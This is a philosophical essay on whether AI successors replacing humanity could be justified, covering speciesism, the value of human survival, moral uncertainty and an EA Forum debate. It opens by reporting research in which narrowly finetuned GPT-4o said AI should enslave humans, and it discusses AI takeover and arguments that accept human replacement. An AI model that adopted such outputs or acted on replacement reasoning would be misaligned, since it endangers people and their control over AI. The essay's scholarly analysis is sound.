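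In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues tested how firmly a model holds its values. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

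This result partly supports each side. The model seems to have learned its good traits as one set and its bad traits as another, so a developer who got most of an AI's values right might get the rest right too. That would make the mind Yudkowsky imagines, which has every human value except boredom, less likely to arise by accident. But a small amount of training on a narrow task was enough to replace one set with the other, and a civilization of AI systems would keep training its own successors for a very long time.

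Some evidence about boredom comes from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other. Almost every conversation turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. After 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, and some ended in emoji or near silence. These conversations were very unlike the squabbling factions in Alexander's optimistic story. But they may be very weak evidence of what AI systems would do with a galaxy, because two copies of one agreeable model with no task and no outside news have little to disagree about.

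A more useful experiment would give different models their own memories, resources and projects for months at a time. Researchers could see whether the models developed new interests or kept repeating the same activities. They could also check whether the models kept promises to weaker parties when they could gain by breaking them without penalty, and whether they changed their minds when they heard a good argument from someone with no power to retrain them. Researchers would learn much less from testing a model on moral philosophy, because an intelligent enough paperclip maximizer could get a perfect score.

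## Whether preferring humanity is a prejudice

Many people would rather that humans carried on, even if an AI civilization could have excellent values. According to Musk, Larry Page called this preference speciesist. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. *Science and Speciesism* explains that Singer's criticism rests on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species has them.

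Suppose a human and an AI are in equally severe pain, and a doctor can relieve only one of them. Under Singer's principle, picking the human simply for being human is wrong, just as picking a white patient for being white would be. Race is irrelevant because pain is equally bad for people of any race. If the AI feels the same pain, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should matter.

Singer thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal, because humans are usually more self-aware, rational and able to act morally. But individuals have these traits to different degrees, and a human embryo has none of them. A future AI might have them all more fully than we do. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds a similar view, accepts that smarter beings would have a stronger right to live.

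The charge of prejudice applies only to people who would still choose humans if AI systems were sentient, kind and equally happy. Someone who prefers humans because they doubt that AI systems feel anything, or fear what AI systems would do with power, has a reason that isn't about species.

Savulescu tests that preference by imagining that half the people around us turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species never mattered to us. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. This is a good reply, but it makes machines harder to exclude. If a silicon neighbour can be human in the everyday sense, some AI successors might be too.

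### Important to us

The best-known defence of preferring humans is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Williams agrees with the critics that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks nothing else has any either, because the universe has no point of view. In his view, people can put humans first just because humans are more important to us, which he finds unsurprising, without believing that humans are more important in any absolute sense.

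He then asks the critics why rationality and self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If those traits count because we value them, being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are relying on the cosmic ranking they were supposed to have given up.

In Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel uses the same idea against successionists. When they say that a more valuable species should take our place, she asks whom it would be more valuable to. Value is "always value to someone", she argues, and we are valuable to ourselves. This is an effective answer to the AI company researcher who told her that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with human extinction, since on her account there is no cosmic level from which to judge value.

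Samuel's principle rules out value that matters to nobody. It is less effective against Shiller, because the lives of sentient successors would matter to those successors, just as ours matter to us. The principle gives no way to decide whose value should come first when two groups want the same planet.

The philosopher Ned Hettinger raises a similar problem for Williams in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. We can only judge from a human point of view, but that doesn't settle what we should conclude. A person who says that suffering is equally bad in any creature is also judging from that point of view. Hettinger seems right. Williams shows that preferring humans needn't involve a mistake about the universe, but the preference could still be unfair.

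Williams also attacks the ideal of impartiality. Utilitarians often imagine an observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally, and treat this observer's judgement as a guide to what is best. Williams thinks the experience would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would help, since no sane person could bear so much pain, whatever pleasures came with it. But an observer overwhelmed by pain would be a poor judge of whether the pleasures were worth it. The thought experiment is better evidence that nobody can care equally about everyone than that it would be wrong to try to be fair.

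### Aliens who want to improve us

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of that attachment. In a darker version, they know our history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us.

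He expects that some humans would collaborate with the aliens and others would resist. People who reject the human prejudice might feel reluctant to go along with their own removal, but he doesn't see how they could be sure this reluctance wasn't another prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Grau quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject our tribal instinct and accept it. Savulescu thinks people could still resist out of self-interest, even if the aliens were morally right. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who rejects the human prejudice can justify resistance on moral grounds.

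Humans can justify defending themselves without appealing to loyalty to their species. People often confuse the claim that humans may defend themselves with the claims that humans matter more than other beings or that only humans matter. Suppose a surgeon wants to kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. The visitor may fight back without claiming to matter more than the patients, because nobody may kill an innocent person for their organs.

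The same is true if humanity is the visitor and a trillion happy machines are the patients. A person could resist while believing that a machine's life is worth as much as their own, or more. The right also covers people's minds, so the gentler aliens would need permission before removing anyone's prejudices. A strict utilitarian will deny that anyone has such a right, but must then also side with the surgeon, at least if the operation has no bad side effects.

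Williams mentions the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who said of striking down an attacking tiger that he was defending "not my right, but myself". The visitor can make a stronger claim, because a surgeon, unlike a tiger, does wrong by attacking. The same would be true of an AI that understood what it was doing.

This right doesn't allow humans to destroy or mistreat AI systems that threaten nobody. It also gives no grounds for objecting to Successors if people freely choose to stop having children, because nobody is attacking anyone. Anyone who opposes a voluntary ending needs some other reason for humanity to continue.

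Williams would not base that reason on the claim that only humans matter, because he thinks sympathy for animals is part of being humane. He also doesn't think that humans and aliens would have to live together if they agreed about morality. They might be so different that it would be best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep apart.

### Loyalty to a family and loyalty to a species

A mother who rescues her own child from a fire before a stranger's isn't prejudiced, and she needn't think her child is objectively more important. Some recent critics of successionism apply this reasoning to humanity, arguing that people may protect their own line of descent without first proving that it is the best one. Williams likewise thinks we already practise loyalty to our species. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

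The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about "my people". Williams replies that the two attitudes work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about black people's intelligence or character that served to protect an unjust system. People who favour humans seldom look for a further reason, because "it's a human being" already seems to be one. Savulescu rightly points out that a racist could also stop giving reasons and would be no less prejudiced. Williams concedes that the difference doesn't prove his case.

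Williams has a better argument for distinguishing speciesism from racism, but it doesn't carry over to AI. Animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so with them the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced, because they can ask him to justify himself. An advanced AI could do the same. Williams himself says that a human who thought the only question about aliens was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So one of the clearest differences between speciesism and racism disappears for the beings that successionists want to create.

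Loyalty permits favoritism only within limits. A mother may pay for her own child's piano lessons and not a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's piano, and if she is a judge she may not acquit her son. The worst of racism is what it has done to people, such as enslaving them and denying them the vote. If loyalty to humans had the same limits as a mother's loyalty to her child, we could spend our own resources on human descendants, but we could not enslave sentient machines.

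Those limits don't remove the whole worry. A man who gives to charity but helps only white people robs nobody, but there is still something ugly about his giving. The mother shares a life with her child, whereas he shares nothing important with white strangers that he doesn't share with his black neighbours. Hettinger asks whether relationships are what justify loyalty. If they are, loyalty to the species looks rather weak, since nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of the 8 billion people alive, and some people talk to an AI every day.

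A defender of preferring humanity can say that human strangers have more in common than skin colour. They have all been children, they age and die, their bodies hurt in the same places, and they inherit a common history. That is much less than a family shares, but it isn't arbitrary in the way that race is. It seems enough to justify some preference for humans, though not ignoring all other beings.

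If the AI systems in Successors are sentient, they have ten times as much welfare as the later humans in Continue. Someone who multiplied human welfare by a fixed number would have to use a number above 10 to prefer Continue. If there were ten times as many AI systems, the number would have to be above 100. Whatever the multiplier, enough sentient AI systems would outweigh humanity. But loyalty to humanity may be less like a multiplier than like the loyalty of a mother, who wouldn't give up her child for any number of happier children.

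The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will be partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favour extinction. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between the two. On this account, the case for prolonging humanity depends on what those generations happen to love, and it would be much weaker if they came to love their AI heirs more than the prospect of human grandchildren.

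### Humanity as something worth keeping

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) offers a reason to ensure that humanity survives that doesn't depend on partiality toward humans. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it produces, and the right response to such value is to sustain it. Frick uses this view to explain how humanity's survival could matter even if we have no duty to maximize the number of happy lives.

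Someone who values Welsh for its own sake has a reason to keep it alive, even though no unborn child has a claim to be taught it, and they need not want as many Welsh speakers as possible. Similarly, final value can make Continue better than No Children without giving anyone a complaint about never being born, and without implying that ten times as many humans would be ten times as good.

The charge of speciesism mostly doesn't apply to Frick's view. People can see that the extinction of tigers would be a loss, and a fair-minded alien could see the same about the extinction of humanity. But the alien could also recognize the value of an AI civilization, so Frick's reason for preserving humanity isn't automatically a reason to prefer humanity to that civilization.

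It is hard to say what gives humanity its value. If it is a way of life, as Frick's case of generations that each start from scratch suggests, AI successors might carry it on. If the value lies in the biological species instead, critics will ask why that particular animal should matter so much.

One defence of preferring humanity draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose work Frick cites. Cohen thought we have reason to keep particular valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. A town needn't demolish its medieval church just because an architect has designed a finer one. This view directly opposes replaceability, and it would count against giving up humanity for slightly better successors. It counts less against giving up humanity for vastly better ones, since Cohen didn't think we should keep existing things no matter what we would forgo. It might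 also require keeping only a small number of humans, as Shiller suggested. And it would equally support keeping an AI civilization once one existed and had value of its own.

### Whether AI could come after us

Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a second case, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but humans have become infertile and no child has been born for more than 25 years. Scheffler expects that in either case most of us would lose heart and see much less point in cancer research, novels and political reform.

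The infertility case is more revealing because nobody in it loses a friend or relative early. The only people missing are strangers who would have been born later. By contrast, hardly anyone is troubled that everyone now alive will one day die. Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. If he is right, wanting humanity to continue is no more a prejudice than wanting one's work to be useful.

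Mark Johnston, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, thinks its argument makes humanity sound like a Ponzi scheme. If people can have valuable lives only when others with valuable lives come after them, then the last generation's lives can't be valuable. Neither can their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans. Since humanity will certainly end one day, nobody's life would ever have had value. Johnston points to joys that don't depend on future generations, such as eating, music, games and the company of friends.

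This seems decisive against the claim that all value depends on the future, but Scheffler can still claim that much of it does. Johnston also notes that people who care only about their own projects might be satisfied if humanity lasted a few more generations. Scheffler's cases therefore count heavily against an ending that people can see coming, and hardly at all against one thousands of years away. Some generation would still have to be the last, and its members would be in the same situation as the characters in James's novel.

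AI successors might spare the last humans that. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Scheffler considers robots that would care for the last humans and doesn't think they would be enough. Such robots could make old age more comfortable, but they wouldn't carry on anything people had started.

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that more humanlike machines might make better successors. The infertility case suggests that the people who outlive us needn't be our own children, since the loss of strangers is enough to demoralize us. Danaher infers that we need successors, whatever they are made of, who live roughly as we do, care about similar things and build on our art and knowledge. If they were also less prone to disease, our projects would be more likely to continue. He doesn't say we should stop having human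 children, because we could have both biological and artificial offspring.

Whether AI successors could carry on a human project depends on the project. They could continue mathematics, write history and explore other planets. But one of Danaher's own examples is a person who spends a lifetime searching for a cure for cancer, and that search would lose its point if nobody were left who needed the cure, or if the only ones left were successors who never fell ill. Such successors would also have no use for a midwife's skills or a cook's family recipe. A novelist's work might keep part of its value, since successors could admire the prose even if they had never grown old or been jealous.

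The successors would also have to live in a way we could respect. Johnston says that a human future of warring Mafia families, or of nothing but reality television, would demoralize him as much as no future at all. A future in which AIs only made paperclips would be no better. Scheffler's argument therefore allows for some AI successors, but they would have to be a good deal like us, and even then they would preserve the value of only some of what we do.

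### Where loyalty would end

Humans could change into something else gradually, though most people picture humans on one side and machines on the other. Samuel accepts that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed our diet and reshaped our jaws. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys our books. It would be odd to mourn this as the end of us.

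Sauchelli then supposes that people must gradually replace most of their bodies with artificial parts to keep their brains working. Whether they survive depends on what we are. If each of us is a living organism, we eventually cease to exist during the replacement. If each of us is a mind, we may live through it, and on some theories an AI with the right kind of mind could be one of us from the start. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because they may lack the kind of consciousness we have. But Sauchelli is unpersuaded by Finneron-Burns's requirement that humanity have human bodies, and asks for a stronger reason why bodily kinship should guide our choices.

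If each generation kept 99% of the traits it inherited and changed the rest, people would still have 37% of our traits after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, but less than 1% after 500. We would recognize almost nothing in those later people, even though every parent along the way would have recognized their child as one of their own.

Someone loyal to humanity could end that loyalty at the point where biologists would declare a new species, but it would be strange to love a child less for being born after that point. Loyalty could instead depend on how closely a being resembles us, in which case an AI that was very like us might have a stronger claim to it than our remote descendants. Or loyalty could extend to all our successors, even machines, as long as each generation freely chose the changes that led to them. This seems closest to how families work, since people don't disown grandchildren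 for having strange ideas.

Following the chain doesn't commit anyone to accepting an AI that a company builds from scratch. That AI would replace the chain instead of extending it, and most people would have had no part in the decision. Speed matters for the same reason, since slow changes let each generation see how the last step turned out before it takes another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are two moral worldviews* suggests that people are comfortable with different speeds of change. The commenter asks how much agreement we should require before choosing between genetic changes, uploading and AI, and how much help we owe to people who would rather wait for the second version of a technology before uploading.

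Slow change can still leave people with little choice, for instance if every employer requires a brain implant. Some people would refuse every step. If Torres is right that ordinary humans wouldn't last long beside superior beings, those people would die out whether their successors began as human children or as computer programs.

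## Whether an irreversible choice can be justified under moral uncertainty

Someone can believe that a world without humans would be no worse, or even better, and still deny that anyone may bring it about. Similarly, a nephew may be right that his aunt's money would do more good if she died tonight, because she has left it to a children's hospital, but he still may not poison her. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, surveys what determines the value of humanity's future and considers only how good outcomes are. He assumes that this has some bearing on what people ought to do, but leaves open whether other things do too. Most arguments for accepting extinction or replacement are also about outcomes, so anyone who wants to act on them also has to show what they are permitted to do to everyone else.

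### Killing people and risking their lives

Contractualism includes a side constraint against killing people to produce a better result. Benatar and Shiller also accept one, and Sutton wants succession to be voluntary. The total view and strict negative utilitarianism have no such constraint unless someone adds it.

Extinction would be very hard to bring about without killing people or overriding their wishes about having children, because even a small minority who had children could keep the species going. If 99.9% of people chose not to have children, the other 0.1% would still number 8 million, which is more than enough.

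Companies building superintelligence don't intend to kill anyone, but they may be risking everyone's life. Banning every risk to other people's lives would be too strict, since it would forbid driving. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work Mogensen discusses, holds that we should take only those risks on others' behalf that nobody could reasonably reject. On her view, we should follow a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. She thinks that limit is close to giving the worse half of the possible results five times as much weight as the better half, so the better result of a coin flip would get a weight of one-sixth instead of a half.

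Even that much caution would not rule out Bostrom's gamble, in which people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if a launch succeeds. At a 50% risk of immediate death, a person at Buchak's limit would value the launch at 1,400/6, or about 233 years. If we extend the same caution to other odds by raising the chance of success to the power of 2.585, which turns a half into a sixth, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 75%. Under Buchak's rule, we follow people's own attitudes to risk where we know them, which protects them better because many would refuse this gamble.

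Mogensen gives a case in which everyone affected would choose the option that is certain to produce less welfare. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive welfare that depends on the draw. With a small bonus of 0.005 units each in Gamble A, the figures are:

| Tickets | Gamble A: Afryea | Gamble A: Beom-seok | Gamble B: Afryea | Gamble B: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
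| 1–89 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 2 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 5.005 | 2.005 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2.005 | 2 | 0 |

Gamble A gives 0.01 units more in total than gamble B whichever ticket comes up. But if both people are moderately cautious, Afryea prefers the certain 2 units in B, and Beom-seok prefers a 10% chance of 5 units to an 11% chance of about 2. Choosing A would override both people's preferences to increase the total. Mogensen concludes that a duty to choose B would come from respect for persons and not from the value of outcomes, so he leaves such duties out of his survey. They matter a great deal when deciding whether to replace humanity, because the people affected could still have a complaint even if total welfare were guaranteed to rise.

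### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory is correct, and it can remain even when we know all the other facts. Some philosophers deny that it should affect our choices. Among those who think it should, the simplest proposal is to follow the theory you find most likely. Another is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying the value each theory gives an option by your confidence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest sum.

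Suppose someone must choose between Continue and No Children, and divides their confidence between three theories:

| Theory | Confidence | Advantage of Continue (trillions) | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting view | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Total view | 30% | +8 | +2.4 |
| Only suffering counts | 10% | −16 | −1.6 |
| All three | 100% | | +0.8 |

The person-affecting view is the most likely theory, but it ranks the options equally, so following it gives no reason to choose one over another. The result also depends on how finely we divide the theories. If we counted three versions of the person-affecting view separately, at 20% each, the total view would become the most likely theory, and following it would mean choosing Continue. Expected choiceworthiness also favours Continue, but only narrowly. Moving five percentage points of confidence from the person-affecting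 view to the view that only suffering counts would produce a tie.

The person-affecting view is the most likely theory here, but it doesn't affect the sum because it is indifferent between the options. It would have little influence even if it favoured one of them. Suppose that keeping humanity going would reduce the welfare of the people alive tonight by a tenth, or 0.032 trillion units. Someone 99% sure of the person-affecting view and 1% sure of the total view would weigh 0.03 trillion units against continuing and 0.08 trillion in favour, so the total view would decide the matter. If the future were a hundred times as large, the total view would do so even at a confidence of 0.01%.

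In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord prove that a theory that adds up welfare outweighs one that averages it when the population is large enough, whatever the exchange rate between the two theories. For example, adding a person with 10 units of welfare to 99 people who average 5 raises the total by 10 and the average by 0.05. If there are already 999,999 people averaging 5, the total still rises by 10, but the average rises by only 0.000005. This result needn't favour survival, because views that give special weight to bad lives can also have unlimited stakes, as Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*.

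All these sums require a unit of value to mean the same thing in each theory, and it is hard to say what could make that true. Mogensen describes a proposal to rescale the theories so that the values they assign to the available options are equally spread out. With only two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size in every theory that isn't indifferent, so each of these theories counts in proportion to our confidence in it. Continue would beat No Children by 30 to 10, however large the future was. The drawback is that, given equal confidence, a theory on which one option is barely better counts as much as a theory on which trillions of lives are at stake.

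A third approach is to have the theories bargain. In a "moral parliament", each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, and the delegates make deals. Some versions give too much power to theories you think are unlikely. In *Propose a debate topic I'll run one*, an online discussion, one commenter describes a rule that picks whatever is best for the least satisfied theory. Another objects that a theory with a probability of 0.000001% would then count as much as one with 80%. In the example above, this rule would choose No Children, because Continue is so bad according to the theory that counts only suffering.

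Extinction is also hard to bargain over because humanity can't go partly extinct. The delegates could agree that humanity should survive and spend far more on preventing suffering, or that humans and AI systems should share the universe. Either deal would partly satisfy most theories, while irreversible replacement would leave nothing to bargain with later.

### Survival as a gamble

Mogensen's survey finds that moral uncertainty tends to lower estimates of what the future is worth. No plausible theory treats inequality as good in itself, but some treat it as bad, so uncertainty between them lowers the estimate for any future that contains inequality. Uncertainty about critical-level views, on which adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level, has the same effect. Each later human in Continue has 80 units of welfare, so at a critical level of 100 each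 of their lives would count as a loss of 20. Someone who gave equal credence to this view and the total view would in effect use a level of 50, and the 100 billion later lives would be worth 3 trillion units instead of 8 trillion.

Mogensen also finds a difficulty for people who think adding happy lives is neutral but want humanity to survive for some other reason, such as its value as a species. He compares three possible worlds:

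| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | – |
| Second | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

If adding Beom-seok is neutral, the third world is no better than the first. But the third is better than the second, because it has more welfare, distributed equally. So the second can't be better than the first, even though Afryea gains a unit and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is supposedly neutral. If neutral additions can cancel out that gain, they might also cancel out the value of keeping humanity going.

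Attitudes to risk could count against survival as well. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what follows if we give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. His model has four futures, measured in years of very happy life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
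| Extinction this century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Mediocre | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Long and very happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

Survival has a much higher expected value than extinction because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A cautious person might instead weight outcomes by squaring the probability of doing at least as well as each one. That roughly doubles the weight of the miserable future and cuts the weight of the happy one to 1 in 10 billion, so extinction ranks above survival. Any power above about 1.38 gives the same result.

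Mogensen replies that extinction is risky too. Animals would remain, and if AI had killed us, it might go on to shape this part of the universe according to values much harder to predict than ours. He adds that we don't know how much welfare exists elsewhere, which changes how a cautious person should choose. Someone who squares probabilities would take 2 units of welfare for certain over a coin flip between 1 and 4, because the coin flip scores only 1.75. But if there are already 0, 5 or 10 units elsewhere, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, the same person would choose the coin flip, which scores 5.57 compared with 5.40 for the certain gain.

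With a similar allowance for happy or miserable life on other planets, survival ranks above extinction in Pettigrew's model even for whole-number powers as high as 21. But our decision then depends on distant creatures we can't affect. People who find this absurd have a reason to doubt the whole method of reweighting probabilities, and rejecting that method would also remove Pettigrew's argument for extinction.

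### Waiting to find out

Suppose someone could bring about Successors peacefully, but doesn't know whether the trillion AI systems would be sentient. If p is the probability that they would be, replacing humanity now is worth 80p − 8 trillion units relative to Continue on the total view. The alternative is to find out first. If the AI systems proved sentient, replacement would gain 72 trillion. If they didn't, humanity would carry on and nothing would be lost. Finding out first is therefore worth 72p trillion minus the cost of the delay, and it beats replacing humanity now whenever the delay costs less than

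8 × (1 − p)

trillion units. When p is below 10%, never replacing humanity is better than doing it now, so the delay must cost less than 72p instead.

| Probability of sentience | Replace now | Find out first, before costs | Highest acceptable cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| 90% | 64 | 64.8 | 0.8 |

The case for waiting depends on people being able to answer the question, the choice staying open, and people then choosing well. A fairly good test of sentience might not be enough. If the machines had a 50% chance of being sentient, a test that was right 90% of the time would avoid 3.6 trillion units of expected loss from replacing humanity with unfeeling machines. Wrongly rejecting sentient machines would add exactly as much expected loss, so the test would be worthless even if it were free.

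If the successors started slowly, they would probably lose only a small share of the available resources. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), which hosted part of an online debate about extinction, includes Mikhail Samin's estimate that each year of delay loses a galaxy's worth of resources. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, a thousand years of delay at that rate would lose one part in 20 million.

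Extinction during the wait would lose far more value. If p were 50% and a disaster killed everyone before any successors existed, the expected loss would be 44 trillion units: the 8 trillion for later humans plus half of the 72 trillion. Replacing humanity now would then be better if waiting carried more than about a 9% chance of such a disaster and the AI systems would be safe from it.

People could also lose the choice without dying. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century. A dictator who used AI to stay in power indefinitely might ban research on sentience, or ignore its results and create millions of sentient servants. Waiting keeps options open only if people also prevent this kind of lock-in.

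Pessimists most doubt the last assumption, that people will choose well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think humanity's survival is good on balance, but not because later generations could decide whether to settle space. In most of the bad futures they foresee, indifferent or malicious agents are in charge and would decide worse than we would today. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same argument, but treats it as a reason to work on improving the future rather than to make extinction more likely.

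For a pessimist, human survival may be the irreversible mistake. Mogensen notes that if humans died out and only animals remained, the brightening Sun would boil the seas and end all suffering on Earth within one to two billion years. If humanity or its successors spread to other stars, suffering could last far longer and occur in many more places, and nobody could call the settlers back.

This is a strong objection to expanding quickly, but it is compatible with keeping humanity going on Earth for now. Someone unsure whether the future would be good could delay both replacement and settling other stars. Delay would suit most people who are divided between moral theories, provided it isn't too dangerous, but not a strict negative utilitarian, for whom 8 billion people add 16 billion units of suffering every year.

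### The 2025 forum debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the online Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether extra effort would do more good by preventing extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. Users voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists the posts from the debate.

The votes are hard to interpret because the organizers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. By that definition, it would not count as extinction if AI killed all humans and built a civilization. MacAskill warned on the EA Forum that this would confuse people, since most work on AI safety would then count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. One voter, William Kiely, said he had ignored the definition. Tremlett, who ran the debate, suggested counting a takeover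 by AI without moral value as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what has moral value would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

Tremlett favoured preventing extinction, partly because of moral uncertainty. He argued that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas most moral views recommend preventing extinction. Kenneth Diao replied that if our visions of the future are unreliable, the future may turn out badly, which weakens the case for preventing extinction. Shiller thought that few people were working out how to reach a worthwhile future, while everyone has reason to worry about extinction. Another user thought the debate should not have happened in public, because few projects only prevent extinction or only improve the future, and discussing the trade-off could alienate potential allies.

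John Salter expected the far future to be bad on balance. When someone asked why he didn't try to make extinction more likely, he answered that this would be hard to do without breaking rules such as those against lying and killing. Michael St Jules pointed out that a person with this view could still openly try to persuade others to stop working to prevent extinction.
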